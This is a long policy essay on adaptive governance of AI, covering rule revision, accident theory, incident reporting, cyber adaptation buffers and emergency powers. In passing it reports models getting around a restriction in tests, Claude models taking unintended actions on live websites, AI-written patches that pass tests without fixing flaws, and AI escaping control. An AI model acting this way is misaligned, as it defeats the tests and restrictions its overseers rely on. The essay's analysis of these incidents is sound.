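Cost is the most obvious reason. Monitoring is expensive, and the people who pay for an experiment may not be the ones who benefit. Benefits may also take decades to arrive, and at a discount rate of 3% a year, a benefit of $100 in 30 years is worth only about $41 today. But Walters thought managers often compared the cost of an experiment with the wrong alternative. On the Hudson River, power stations could have closed for refuelling at the same time every second year to test whether this helped young fish survive. The experiment would have cost several million dollars a year. Environmental groups wanted cooling towers that might cost $1 billion, so even a 10% chance of having to build them meant an expected cost of $100 million.

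Officials also fear visible mistakes. Many believe that politicians will stop trusting an agency that admits uncertainty, and that changing a rule looks weak. Delay can be rational for them, because action brings immediate complaints while the harm from waiting may appear when somebody else is in charge. Rules also have to be credible, because a company has less reason to spend money complying with a rule that may soon disappear.

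The groups that agencies regulate or work with don't necessarily push for revision either. McCray and colleagues suggest that firms may prefer a stable bad rule to a changing one, and that public-interest groups may worry about repeatedly fighting better-funded opponents. Walters wrote that scientists and managers often saw experiments as a threat to their research programmes. In the Everglades, the disagreement was partly between conservation goals, because some endangered birds had done well under the existing water controls and might suffer if managers restored the natural flow.

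Even a good system can decay without steady funding. The American experts who set recommended intakes of vitamins and other nutrients used to review them about every five years. After their core funding ended in 1995, they had to find sponsors for each review separately. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, expects that AI indicators without steady funding will likewise be reduced to occasional check-ins that fail to give early warning.

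The successful programmes share two features that help them resist these pressures. Someone outside the agency usually imposed the programme, as Congress did with the air pollution reviews. The programmes also separate the people who assess the evidence from those who decide whether to change the rule. Accident investigators who don't certify aircraft, for example, have less reason to hide a certification mistake.

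### AI rules under revision

AI lacks most of the conditions that make adaptive governance easier. Dietz and colleagues list cheap monitoring, a moderate pace of change, users who know and trust one another, the ability to exclude outsiders, and users' support for enforcement. The leading AI developers are few and know each other well, but the public can see little of what happens inside them, and anyone can download an open-weight model. The pace of change may be the worst problem. If an important new capability arrived every six months, ten would appear between five-year reviews.

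The European Union's AI Act requires the European Commission to consider every year whether to change the list of banned practices and the list of high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. The Act's first major amendment, the Digital Omnibus, took effect in July 2026. It banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material and "nudification" apps, which use AI to undress people in photographs. The Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) reports that the ban began to apply in December. The amendment also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Most of these had been due in August 2026 and the rest a year later. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

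In the winter of 2025–26, users of the chatbot Grok made large numbers of sexualised images of real women and children. Lawmakers responded quickly to this new harm and had a ban in force within a year.

The Commission proposed the delay because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and many countries hadn't yet appointed enforcement authorities. Under its original proposal, the duties would have begun a set time after the Commission confirmed that the standards were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. Lawmakers instead chose fixed dates, which are easier for companies to plan around but apply whether or not the standards and authorities are ready.

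There is a good argument for not enforcing rules that companies can't interpret. But the standards being late is not evidence that AI hiring or credit systems are safer than legislators thought when they passed the Act. Digital-rights groups called the proposal a rollback. The delay also postpones record-keeping and serious-incident reporting, which would help show whether the rules work.

A company can change its own rules much faster. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if it couldn't implement the necessary safeguards. In February 2026, it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. It also found that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed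 a dangerous threshold, and that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. It promised instead to publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

Mengesha describes a provision in Anthropic's policy that had already allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without those safeguards. Mengesha approves of stating such conditions openly, but points out that this one relaxes a commitment without reducing the harm.

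Critics see the February decision as part of a race. In November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the dropped commitment, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

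The strongest objection to the decision concerns its timing. A promise to pause matters most when rivals are close, because a company without close rivals loses little by slowing down. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, so competition alone was hardly new evidence. Every other company can also cite its competitors as a reason not to pause, and if they all do, none will.

On the other hand, if three rivals are a few months behind, one company's pause delays a dangerous capability by a few months at most. The unclear test results were also a real finding. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate policy, in which players stopped investing in prevention when they didn't know where the catastrophic threshold was, even though they all preferred to cooperate. A promise to stop if others do could still help, but only if the others know about it and believe it. This is one reason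 Mengesha proposes a public registry of such plans.

### Telling learning from retreat

Loosening a rule can be a legitimate adaptation. Some of the American air quality reviews relaxed limits, and a regulator that could only tighten rules would end up enforcing unnecessary precautions. The direction of a change matters less than whether officials learned something about the danger or the rule's effects and had said beforehand what would justify a change.

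| Change | What prompted it | Did anyone set the conditions in advance? | Protection afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Thames defences | The barrier was closing more often | Yes, through ten indicators and regular reviews | Stronger |
| American limits on fine particles | Studies linking smaller particles to illness | Yes, through reviews required by law | Stronger |
| EU nudification ban | A new and widespread abuse | Partly, through a yearly review of banned practices | Stronger |
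| EU delay for high-risk AI | Late standards and missing authorities | No | Weaker until at least December 2027 |
| Anthropic's dropped pause commitment | Competition, unclear tests and slow governments | Only for lowering safeguards | Weaker, with more public reporting |

By this standard, the European delay is closer to retreat than the ban is, and Anthropic's decision is mixed. Its finding that the tests were unclear was a reason to change the thresholds, but not evidence that the models were less dangerous. Someone who thinks a pause by one company is useless could reasonably reply that giving it up reduced safety only a little. That reply would be more convincing if people outside Anthropic had assessed the evidence before the company changed its policy, as outside scientists do for air pollution.

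The delayed European duties are due to begin on 2 December 2027. If they do, and the standards are ready, lawmakers will have corrected a timetable that was too ambitious. A second postponement would be much harder to defend if no one had studied how the unregulated systems had affected job applicants and borrowers in the meantime. For Anthropic, the most informative evidence would be a risk report that led the company to hold back a model while a competitor released one.

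## Safety practices that can be sustained for decades

A company that has run AI agents for three years without a serious accident may have good safety practices, or it may have been lucky, and its own staff can't easily tell which. Researchers have argued about the same problem in nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and space shuttles since the 1980s, and they disagree about how far good management can prevent accidents. The answer matters more the longer a dangerous system has to run, because an organisation with only a 1% chance of a major accident each year has a 26% chance of at least one in 30 years.

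### Accidents in well-run organisations

Jackson applies to AI agents a theory that the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Several faults there, each minor, together wrecked the reactor. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators assumed it had closed. Another instrument seemed to show that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling.

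Perrow thought such accidents were unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't see at the time. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last so quickly, and with so little slack, that people can't stop a failure from spreading. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a muddle in one department rarely stops lectures in another. A nuclear plant is complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow called its accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, even if they are rare.

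The usual remedies can conflict. Operators need freedom to work out what is happening in a complex system, but if the system is also tightly coupled, they need to follow prepared instructions at once. Extra safety devices also add parts that can interact. Perrow therefore wanted to abandon a few technologies, including nuclear power, and to redesign others. A hospital whose AI agents order drugs, schedule nurses and pay suppliers through the same software could loosen the coupling by holding every unusual order for an hour.

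A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, asked instead why some dangerous organisations had so few accidents. They studied air traffic control, a nuclear power plant and American aircraft carriers, and called them high-reliability organisations. These organisations trained constantly and had people check one another's work. When the work intensified, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank. They also rewarded people for admitting mistakes. On the carrier *Carl Vinson*, a seaman reported losing a tool on the flight deck. Commanders diverted airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew found it, and the next day they commended the seaman at a ceremony.

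Aircraft carriers are an encouraging example because much of the crew changes every few years and the ship still runs safely. The regulator in year 26 of the thirty-year illustration would also have to stay competent after losing most of the people who worked there in year 2. But a carrier crew rehearses the same landings thousands of times, whereas people who oversee AI get a different system every few months. The Berkeley group also chose organisations with good records, so we can't learn from their work how many others had the same habits and still had accidents.

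The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. No weapon had ever detonated by accident, which seemed to support high reliability theory, but Sagan found a long series of close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons before an officer stopped them on the runway. An alarm system meant to make the bases safer had caused the danger, as Perrow would expect. Sagan also found that military units often had reasons to play down such events.

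The habits the Berkeley group described are still worth copying because they make accidents less frequent. Perrow's theory is a reason for organisations to prepare for the accidents that happen anyway.

### How success weakens caution

Good safety habits also weaken over time. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how engineers came to accept the flaw that destroyed the shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. The designers had expected that hot gas would never damage the rubber rings that sealed the booster rockets' joints, but it damaged one on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. Engineers studied the damage, concluded that the ring still had a safety margin, and approved more flights. When later flights came back with worse damage, they expanded the range of damage they considered acceptable.

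The Challenger engineers mostly followed the rules and documented their reasoning, so following procedure more strictly wouldn't have saved the shuttle. Each decision looked reasonable next to the previous one, and hardly anyone compared the latest flight with the original design, a pattern Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the Challenger accident, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. Before the accident, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster. The chance of such a record was 79% if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were. The 24 successes therefore gave very little reason to prefer the managers' figure.

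NASA reformed its safety organisation after *Challenger*, but the reforms failed in less than 17 years. In 2003 it lost the shuttle *Columbia* and another seven people. Foam had been breaking off the fuel tank and hitting the shuttle for years, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. The investigators, with Vaughan's help, found the same pattern as with *Challenger*.

An AI company could drift in the same way. Suppose a model gets around a restriction during a test and does no harm, so staff record it as a known quirk. The next model does it more often, and staff compare it with the last model instead of the original requirement. Conditions that the company sets in advance and outsiders check would help here too, though competition can lead companies to break such promises, as it did with their commitments to pause.

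### Learning between disasters

Accident investigators can learn only from accidents that have happened. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

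The Federal Aviation Administration then invited pilots to report such close calls, but few wanted to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its staff remove identifying details, then pass on the lessons. The aviation agency waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days, provided they involved no crime or accident. NASA has now received more than two million reports.

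Organizations also have to act on the warnings they collect. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found in existing records that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other there 15,214 times in just over three years, and dangerously close in 85 of those cases. The Federal Aviation Administration had this data before the collision but hadn't moved the helicopter route.

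AI has the beginnings of an incident reporting system. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice promise to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. Bernardi and colleagues want governments to require reports more widely and to protect whistleblowers. They also point out that AI often contributes to harm indirectly, which makes incidents harder to recognise. A pilot who nearly hits a mountain usually knows it, but a company may not learn what its AI agent did until somebody reads the logs.

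In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work. The company called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. A police force affected by one incident called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...* (2026).

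With a delay that long, an agent that makes one harmful mistake a day would make about 60 before its developer learned of the problem. Companies therefore need to pay for people or other AI systems to check the logs continually.

An AI reporting system could borrow most of the aviation model. A separate body would receive reports, and companies that report promptly would get limited protection. But a company might use that protection to avoid paying for damage it could have prevented. Lawmakers could address this by letting a prompt report reduce a company's fines but not the compensation it owes the people it harmed.

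### Reducing harm after a capability has spread

Near misses help only if somebody acts on them. Bernardi and colleagues divide the possible actions into avoidance, defence and remedy. One of their examples is a terrorist group using AI to attack critical infrastructure. The table applies their categories to an attack on a power grid.

| Type of measure | What it reduces | Examples |
|---|---|---|
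| Avoidance | The number of attempts | Agreements between countries to track and prosecute attackers; better detection of intruders |
| Defence | The share of attempts that succeed | AI tools that find and fix flaws; networks for sharing warnings |
| Remedy | The damage from each success | Backup power for hospitals; rehearsed plans for restarting the grid; compensation |

The effects of avoidance, defence and remedy multiply. If a country faces ten serious attempts a year, 20% of them succeed and each success costs $50 million, its expected loss is $100 million a year. If avoidance reduces the attempts to eight, defence halves the success rate and remedy halves the cost of each success, the expected loss falls to 8 × 10% × $25 million, or $20 million a year.

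Now suppose a new generation of AI doubles both the number of attempts and the success rate. The loss rises to $80 million, erasing most of the progress. But the remedies still halve the loss, which would be $160 million without them, because they don't depend on how the attackers got into the grid.

Avoidance and defence measures need to be replaced regularly, so Bernardi and colleagues propose a three-step cycle. In the first step, officials work out which risks are coming. For the power grid, they would look at what new models can do before release, where utilities use vulnerable software, and which attacks have already happened. In the second, they identify possible responses and compare their costs and effects, perhaps by trying two kinds of backup system in different regions. In the third, they carry out the best responses and measure the results, for example by timing how long engineers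 take to restart the grid in a drill. They then use the results in the next round.

The steps are simple, but societies can take a very long time to carry them out. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood. Bernardi and colleagues worry that some AI harms, such as unrest caused by mass unemployment, will be much harder to deal with if societies respond late.

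### How much time defenders get

The cycle has to finish within the adaptation buffer, before the dangerous capability becomes widely available. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the buffer can begin before any model has demonstrated the capability, as soon as experts can clearly forecast it.

Companies can therefore lengthen the buffer by keeping their most advanced models private for a while to delay the spread, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. Suppose a model first shows a capability in April and anyone can download a similar one in October. Defenders have six months to prepare, or nine if researchers forecast it in January. If hospitals need a year, nine months is still too short, but it would be enough if they had already done the slowest work, such as replacing software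 that no longer receives updates.

Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Toner thinks falling costs make any such delay temporary. She compares the problem to a world in which a bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch everyone who owned enough soil.

Toner doesn't promise that buffers will be long enough. Several threats could arrive at once, or a new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. The idea also doesn't cover AI systems that escape human control, since the company that builds one faces the danger before anyone else has a copy.

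The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tried to measure how far the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models at cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes tests on 70 short security tasks and on simulated company networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours to get through. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On the networks, it was up to seven months behind. In 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

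The simulated networks had nobody defending them, and AISI used fewer of them than short tasks, so it considers them weaker evidence. It also doesn't assume that open models will match the latest closed ones as quickly. Still, a gap of four to seven months is shorter than many organisations' yearly budget cycle.

### Project Glasswing

Defenders tested the idea in practice in April 2026, when Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software, instead of releasing the model publicly (Davison, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*, 2026). Anthropic described it as the first AI model able to build sophisticated cyberattack tools from start to finish on its own. The programme, called Project Glasswing, later grew.

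By late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models about as capable as Mythos Preview had arrived. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had been available to download since August. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and another estimate suggests that open models take slightly longer to catch up. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that is shortly before Mythos Preview appeared.

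To find out what defenders did in those months, the security researcher Patrick Garrity examined Anthropic's public list of flaws in open-source software, which anyone may use and small teams often maintain. He reports in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that Anthropic had counted 37,966 possible flaws by 2 November but had published entries for only 7,349. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) breaks those entries down.

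| Status on Anthropic's list | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |

Only about 4% of the real, separate flaws on the list were marked as fixed. In the eight weeks before 2 November, Anthropic's count of findings rose by almost 12,000 and its count of fixes rose by 15. At that pace, maintainers would need about 49 years to deal with the reports they already had.

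The true pace is probably faster. Anthropic updates the list only occasionally, and Garrity found 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to the company, about twice as many as it had marked fixed. Some duplicates may be flaws that someone else had already found and fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) also points out that the list covers only open-source projects. It therefore omits repairs that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly make to their own products.

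Those partners seem to have made better use of the time. Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Unlike an open-source project with two volunteers, big companies could put paid engineers on the problem as soon as they got access.

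### Why finding flaws was the easy part

People still had to check the possible software flaws that AI found. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), its models produced more than 29,000 in six months, and its staff reviewed about 6,000. At that rate, reviewing the remaining 23,000 would take almost two more years, even if the models stopped searching. Anthropic responded by letting maintainers request scans and check the results themselves.

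That moved much of the work to people who already had too little time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, assessed 34 reports from Anthropic. They rejected 19, confirmed six as low in severity, and had yet to decide on nine. Checking false reports takes time that maintainers could have spent fixing real flaws, and too many false reports could lead them to ignore later ones.

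AI can't yet be trusted to write all the repairs either. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two advanced models to repair six serious, complicated flaws. The models rarely produced a complete fix that left the rest of the program unchanged. Some of their patches passed the tests without removing the underlying cause. Six difficult cases can't show how well AI handles ordinary flaws, but they are a good reason to keep skilled engineers involved.

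A repair also protects nobody until people install it, and Just Security notes that this has usually taken weeks to months. Publishing a repair can help attackers, because it reveals where the flaw was. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could work out attacks on the Firefox browser from repairs that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. Finding flaws faster could therefore make users less safe for a while if installation doesn't speed up too.

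The backlog may not be very expensive to clear. If each of the 4,866 reports took an engineer ten hours, the work would take 27 engineers about a year. The ten-hour figure is a guess, and someone new to a program may need much longer than the person who wrote it. But the estimate suggests that the main shortage was of people who knew the software and had paid time to repair it. Funders could have arranged to pay some of these people before April, without knowing which model would find the flaws.

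### The PHP emergency

In October, defenders had days instead of months to respond to two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. Researchers had found the flaws with the help of OpenAI and Google models, and PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would strike before website owners could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

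Five days later, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). Defenders had found the flaws first, and large organisations were willing to take their own sites partly offline to protect them. The response was much better than the slow progress on Anthropic's list would suggest, perhaps because everyone could see the danger and the fix was ready.

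*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes the PHP flaws as part of a "Black October" of serious disclosures, and cites a report that emergency security teams were under strain. Lambert, an AI researcher, takes the strain as a sign that the system was working. That is a fair reading of one month, but the same teams can't work through every weekend for 20 years. If such months become common, organisations will need enough staff to work in shifts and rest between them.

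Defenders made partial use of the buffer, and used it best where they already had money and people. Vaughan's work is a reason not to take much comfort from the lack of mass attacks. Website owners could treat October as a near miss and find out how long they took to install the fix, who was away, and which forgotten servers nobody updated. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement from AI safety researchers, similarly treats the response to Mythos as preparation for later generations of AI cyberthreats.

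### Measuring how ready a society is

A government needs something to measure to know whether it would do better next time. Gandhi and colleagues' framework for countries adds a third category, vulnerability, to coping and adaptive capacity. Vulnerability covers the conditions that make a society easier to harm, such as heavy reliance on digital services.

In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (August 2026), Simons, Saeri and colleagues adapted the framework to companies that deploy AI agents. They reasoned that such a company can make society more vulnerable by giving agents wide powers, or more resilient by giving customers good ways to stop the agents. The table shows examples from both versions of the framework.

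| Category | A country facing AI-aided cyberattacks | A company deploying AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Reliance on digital services; number and severity of attacks | How widely customers use its agents; how much the agents may do without approval |
| Coping capacity | Incident response teams; how quickly people install patches | Ways to halt an agent; activity logs; procedures for repairing harm |
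| Adaptive capacity | Training of future specialists; security standards | Testing before release; public reports of incidents; rewards for people who find flaws |

A single overall score could hide a country's most important weakness. If a country scores 90 out of 100 for specialists, 90 for security standards and 10 for installing patches, its average is 63, but its hospitals could still be running software with known flaws. Gandhi and colleagues didn't try to calculate an overall score for Australia. They found detailed public data on its readiness for health emergencies but no equally useful index for cybersecurity. Their framework assesses a country's capacity at one moment, so officials would have to repeat the assessment to notice a decline.

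Simons and colleagues tried their 16 indicators on 21 public documents from Microsoft. They searched for 306 keywords and kept 142 relevant passages. The documents had good coverage of testing, controls on agents' identities and security products, but less on emergency shutdowns, firm limits on risk, repairing harm to other people and disclosing incidents. Simons and colleagues think commercial interest explains the difference, because a company can sell a security product but may lose customers by publicising its failures.

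Simons and colleagues could check only what Microsoft had published, not what it does, and one company can't represent an industry. Nobody has yet tested whether companies that do well on these indicators have fewer or milder incidents. If they don't, companies may be scoring well mostly by writing good documents. The researchers suggest using incident databases to find out, but those databases will be incomplete if companies are reluctant to disclose incidents.

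The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes resilience efforts as uneven and largely untested. Known spending on resilience is small compared with private investment in generative AI, which reached $33.9 billion in 2024. According to Bengio and colleagues, this is partly because the benefits of resilience are spread across society, so any one company has too little incentive to pay for it.

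Institutions can run some tests without waiting for better data or a disaster. One Sunday each year, a hospital can switch a ward to paper and time how long staff take to restore its records from backups. If that takes six hours one year and eleven a few years later, the hospital has lost some of its ability to recover, even if nobody has attacked it.

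## Emergency powers and standing government capacity

A crisis can call for decisions within hours, so most constitutions let the executive act before the legislature has debated the matter, and some let it suspend people's rights. Governments often find it hard to go back to normal afterward. In a single crisis, the main danger is that a government misuses these powers while it has them, but if crises keep coming, it may also never give them up.

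In the thirty-year illustration, a government might take control of bank networks in year 2, forbid layoffs in year 9, censor news about air defences in year 17 and restrict the new AI systems in year 26. Each measure might be reasonable for a few months. But if none of them ended, the government would hold all four powers in year 26, although nobody had voted for that combination. A government that declares an emergency every three years and keeps each one in force for 18 years will have about six at a time.

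One way to avoid this is to limit emergency powers. Another is to reduce the need for them by giving ordinary agencies, before a shock comes, the staff, information and legal authority to handle it.

### How long American emergencies last

In 1973, a Senate committee found four outdated national emergencies still in effect, including one from the 1933 banking crisis, as Becky Little recounts for History.com. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Under the Act, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*. Declaring an emergency gives the president access to more than 130 powers in other laws, including the power to close communications facilities, according to *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO.

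Emergencies have rarely ended at the one-year limit. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 56 emergencies declared by the end of 2015. In June 2026, 24 of them were still in force because presidents had kept renewing them, and ten of those dated from 2001 or earlier. The table shows how much their length varies.

| Subject of the emergency | Declared | Status in June 2026 |
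|---|---|---|
| Iranian government property | November 1979 | In force |
| The September 11 attacks | September 2001 | In force |
| Wage rules after Hurricane Katrina | September 2005 | Ended after eight weeks |
| Foreign hackers | April 2015 | In force |
| The southern border | February 2019 | Ended in January 2021, revived in January 2025 |
| Covid-19 | March 2020 | Ended by Congress in April 2023 |

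Of the 24 long-lived emergencies, 22 rely on a law that presidents mostly use for sanctions against foreign governments, terrorists and criminals. These sanctions have little direct effect on most Americans, so the list isn't evidence that the country has spent decades under anything like martial law. But a president can use an old emergency for a new purpose. In 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI amended the emergency that President Obama had declared over foreign hackers in 2015.

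### Whether emergencies damage democracy

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. An earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the figure at 59%. Lührmann and Rooney compared emergencies to a fever, which is a symptom of illness but may also make the patient worse.

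The main difficulty with this comparison is that a leader who already wants to weaken democracy has an extra reason to declare an emergency, so emergencies and democratic erosion would often occur together even if emergencies did no harm. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 democratic governments have leaders who want to escape the limits on their power. Each of these 200 has a 30% chance of eroding democracy, and each of the other 800 has a 5% chance, whether or not they declare an emergency. If half of the first group and a fifth of the second declare one, democracy erodes in 38 of the 260 countries with emergencies (14.6%) and in 62 of the 740 without (8.4%). Erosion is then 74% more likely in countries with emergencies, even though emergencies cause none of it.

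Lührmann and Rooney accounted for differences such as economic development and inequality, as they explain in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). But a leader's intentions are much harder to measure. One of their examples is Turkey, where President Erdoğan declared an emergency after a failed coup in 2016. The government jailed more than 40,000 people and fired more than 140,000. Emergency decrees made this much easier, but press freedom had been declining for years before the coup. The study is therefore good evidence that an emergency is a warning sign, but weaker evidence of how much damage the emergency itself does.

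Governments sometimes break their own emergency rules. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, classed 115 of 853 emergency declarations as unlawful, and found that autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies. But in *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found that unlawful emergencies in 2020 and 2021 were substantially more likely among democracies, and that violations were more common where the rule of law was stronger. Perhaps independent courts and journalists made violations easier to find. Violations were also more likely where the constitution gave the government more freedom in an emergency, so governments don't seem to break the rules simply because the rules are too strict.

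Extra emergency powers don't reliably save lives. A study of natural disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011 found more deaths, for a given number of people affected, where the constitution gave the executive greater emergency powers. The pattern was much the same whether or not the government had declared an emergency, so something else about these countries may explain it.

The law review essay *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* finds little solid evidence on how terrorism might weaken democracy, but it tentatively puts more weight on the growth of a repressive state and on hostile politics than on emergency powers. Building government capacity in advance carries a similar risk, since a permanent agency can threaten people's freedom without anyone declaring an emergency.

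### Safeguards and how they fail

The simplest safeguard on emergency powers is an expiry date. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, which expanded government surveillance, and set 16 of its provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006, after two short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent. It set new expiry dates for the other two, then repeatedly extended those dates.

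One of the two provisions let investigators demand business records, and the government secretly used it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed this in 2013. When the provision came up for renewal in 2015, Congress let it lapse for a day and then restored it without the mass collection. It expired in 2020, when politicians couldn't agree on another renewal. The expiry date did some good because it forced a vote after the public had learned how the government was using the power. Most of the other provisions had lost their expiry dates long before that.

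Annual expiry under the National Emergencies Act is weaker still, because the president who uses the powers also decides whether to renew the emergency. If an emergency has a 95% chance of renewal each year, it lasts 20 years on average. Congress can end an emergency early, but since a Supreme Court decision in 1983 it has had to pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto. In 2019, both houses voted to end the border emergency. President Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell short of the two-thirds needed to override him.

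A legislature could instead require a larger majority each time it renews emergency powers. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed that a simple majority could approve an emergency for two or three months. The next two months would need 60% of the vote, the two after that 70%, and any later extension 80%. In a chamber with 100 members, 21 opponents could eventually end any emergency, including one that was still necessary, or demand favours for their votes.

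South Africa's constitution has a milder version, which requires a 60% majority for every extension after the first. During the pandemic, however, the government declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary law that let a minister extend it a month at a time, and it lasted about two years. High thresholds also do little where one party dominates. The Recursive reports that El Salvador has repeatedly extended an emergency that began in March 2022 in response to gang violence. President Bukele's party won 54 of the 60 seats in the legislature in the 2024 election, enough to meet even Ackerman's final threshold. If AI shocks recur, a government could also avoid the higher thresholds by declaring a new emergency after each cyberattack, which would need only a simple majority.

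Courts can strike down unlawful measures, but often only after years. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the PATRIOT Act had never authorised the mass collection of phone records, about nine years after officials began using the Act for it. Judges also depend on the government for secret information about the threat. Governments can also block judicial review. After Indira Gandhi's government declared an emergency in India in 1975, it amended the constitution to stop courts from reviewing the declaration. Parliament restored the courts' power only after Gandhi had lost an election. A government may not need to declare a formal emergency. The Israel Democracy Institute says the many presidential orders issued under India's current prime minister, Narendra Modi, amount to undeclared rule by decree.

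The last safeguard is to have one body declare an emergency and another use the powers. In the Roman republic, a consul appointed a dictator, normally someone else, for up to six months. In South Korea, the legislature can end martial law. When the president declared it in December 2024 and sent soldiers to parliament, legislators got inside and voted it down within hours. The safeguard worked because enough of them were willing to go to the building and vote. But Bjørnskov and colleagues found that emergencies were more likely to be unlawful where a second chamber of the legislature had to approve them. Governments that expect a refusal may not ask for approval, or countries with a history of abuse may be more likely to require it.

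### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should build the ability to regulate advanced AI well, but hold back on most of the regulation until they know it is needed. They start from four assumptions:

- AI might change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and developers might build it within ten years.
- Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what its risks and benefits will be, or how best to manage them.
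- A technology with such important civilian and military uses will need some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build that capacity, so they can't wait until the technology has arrived.

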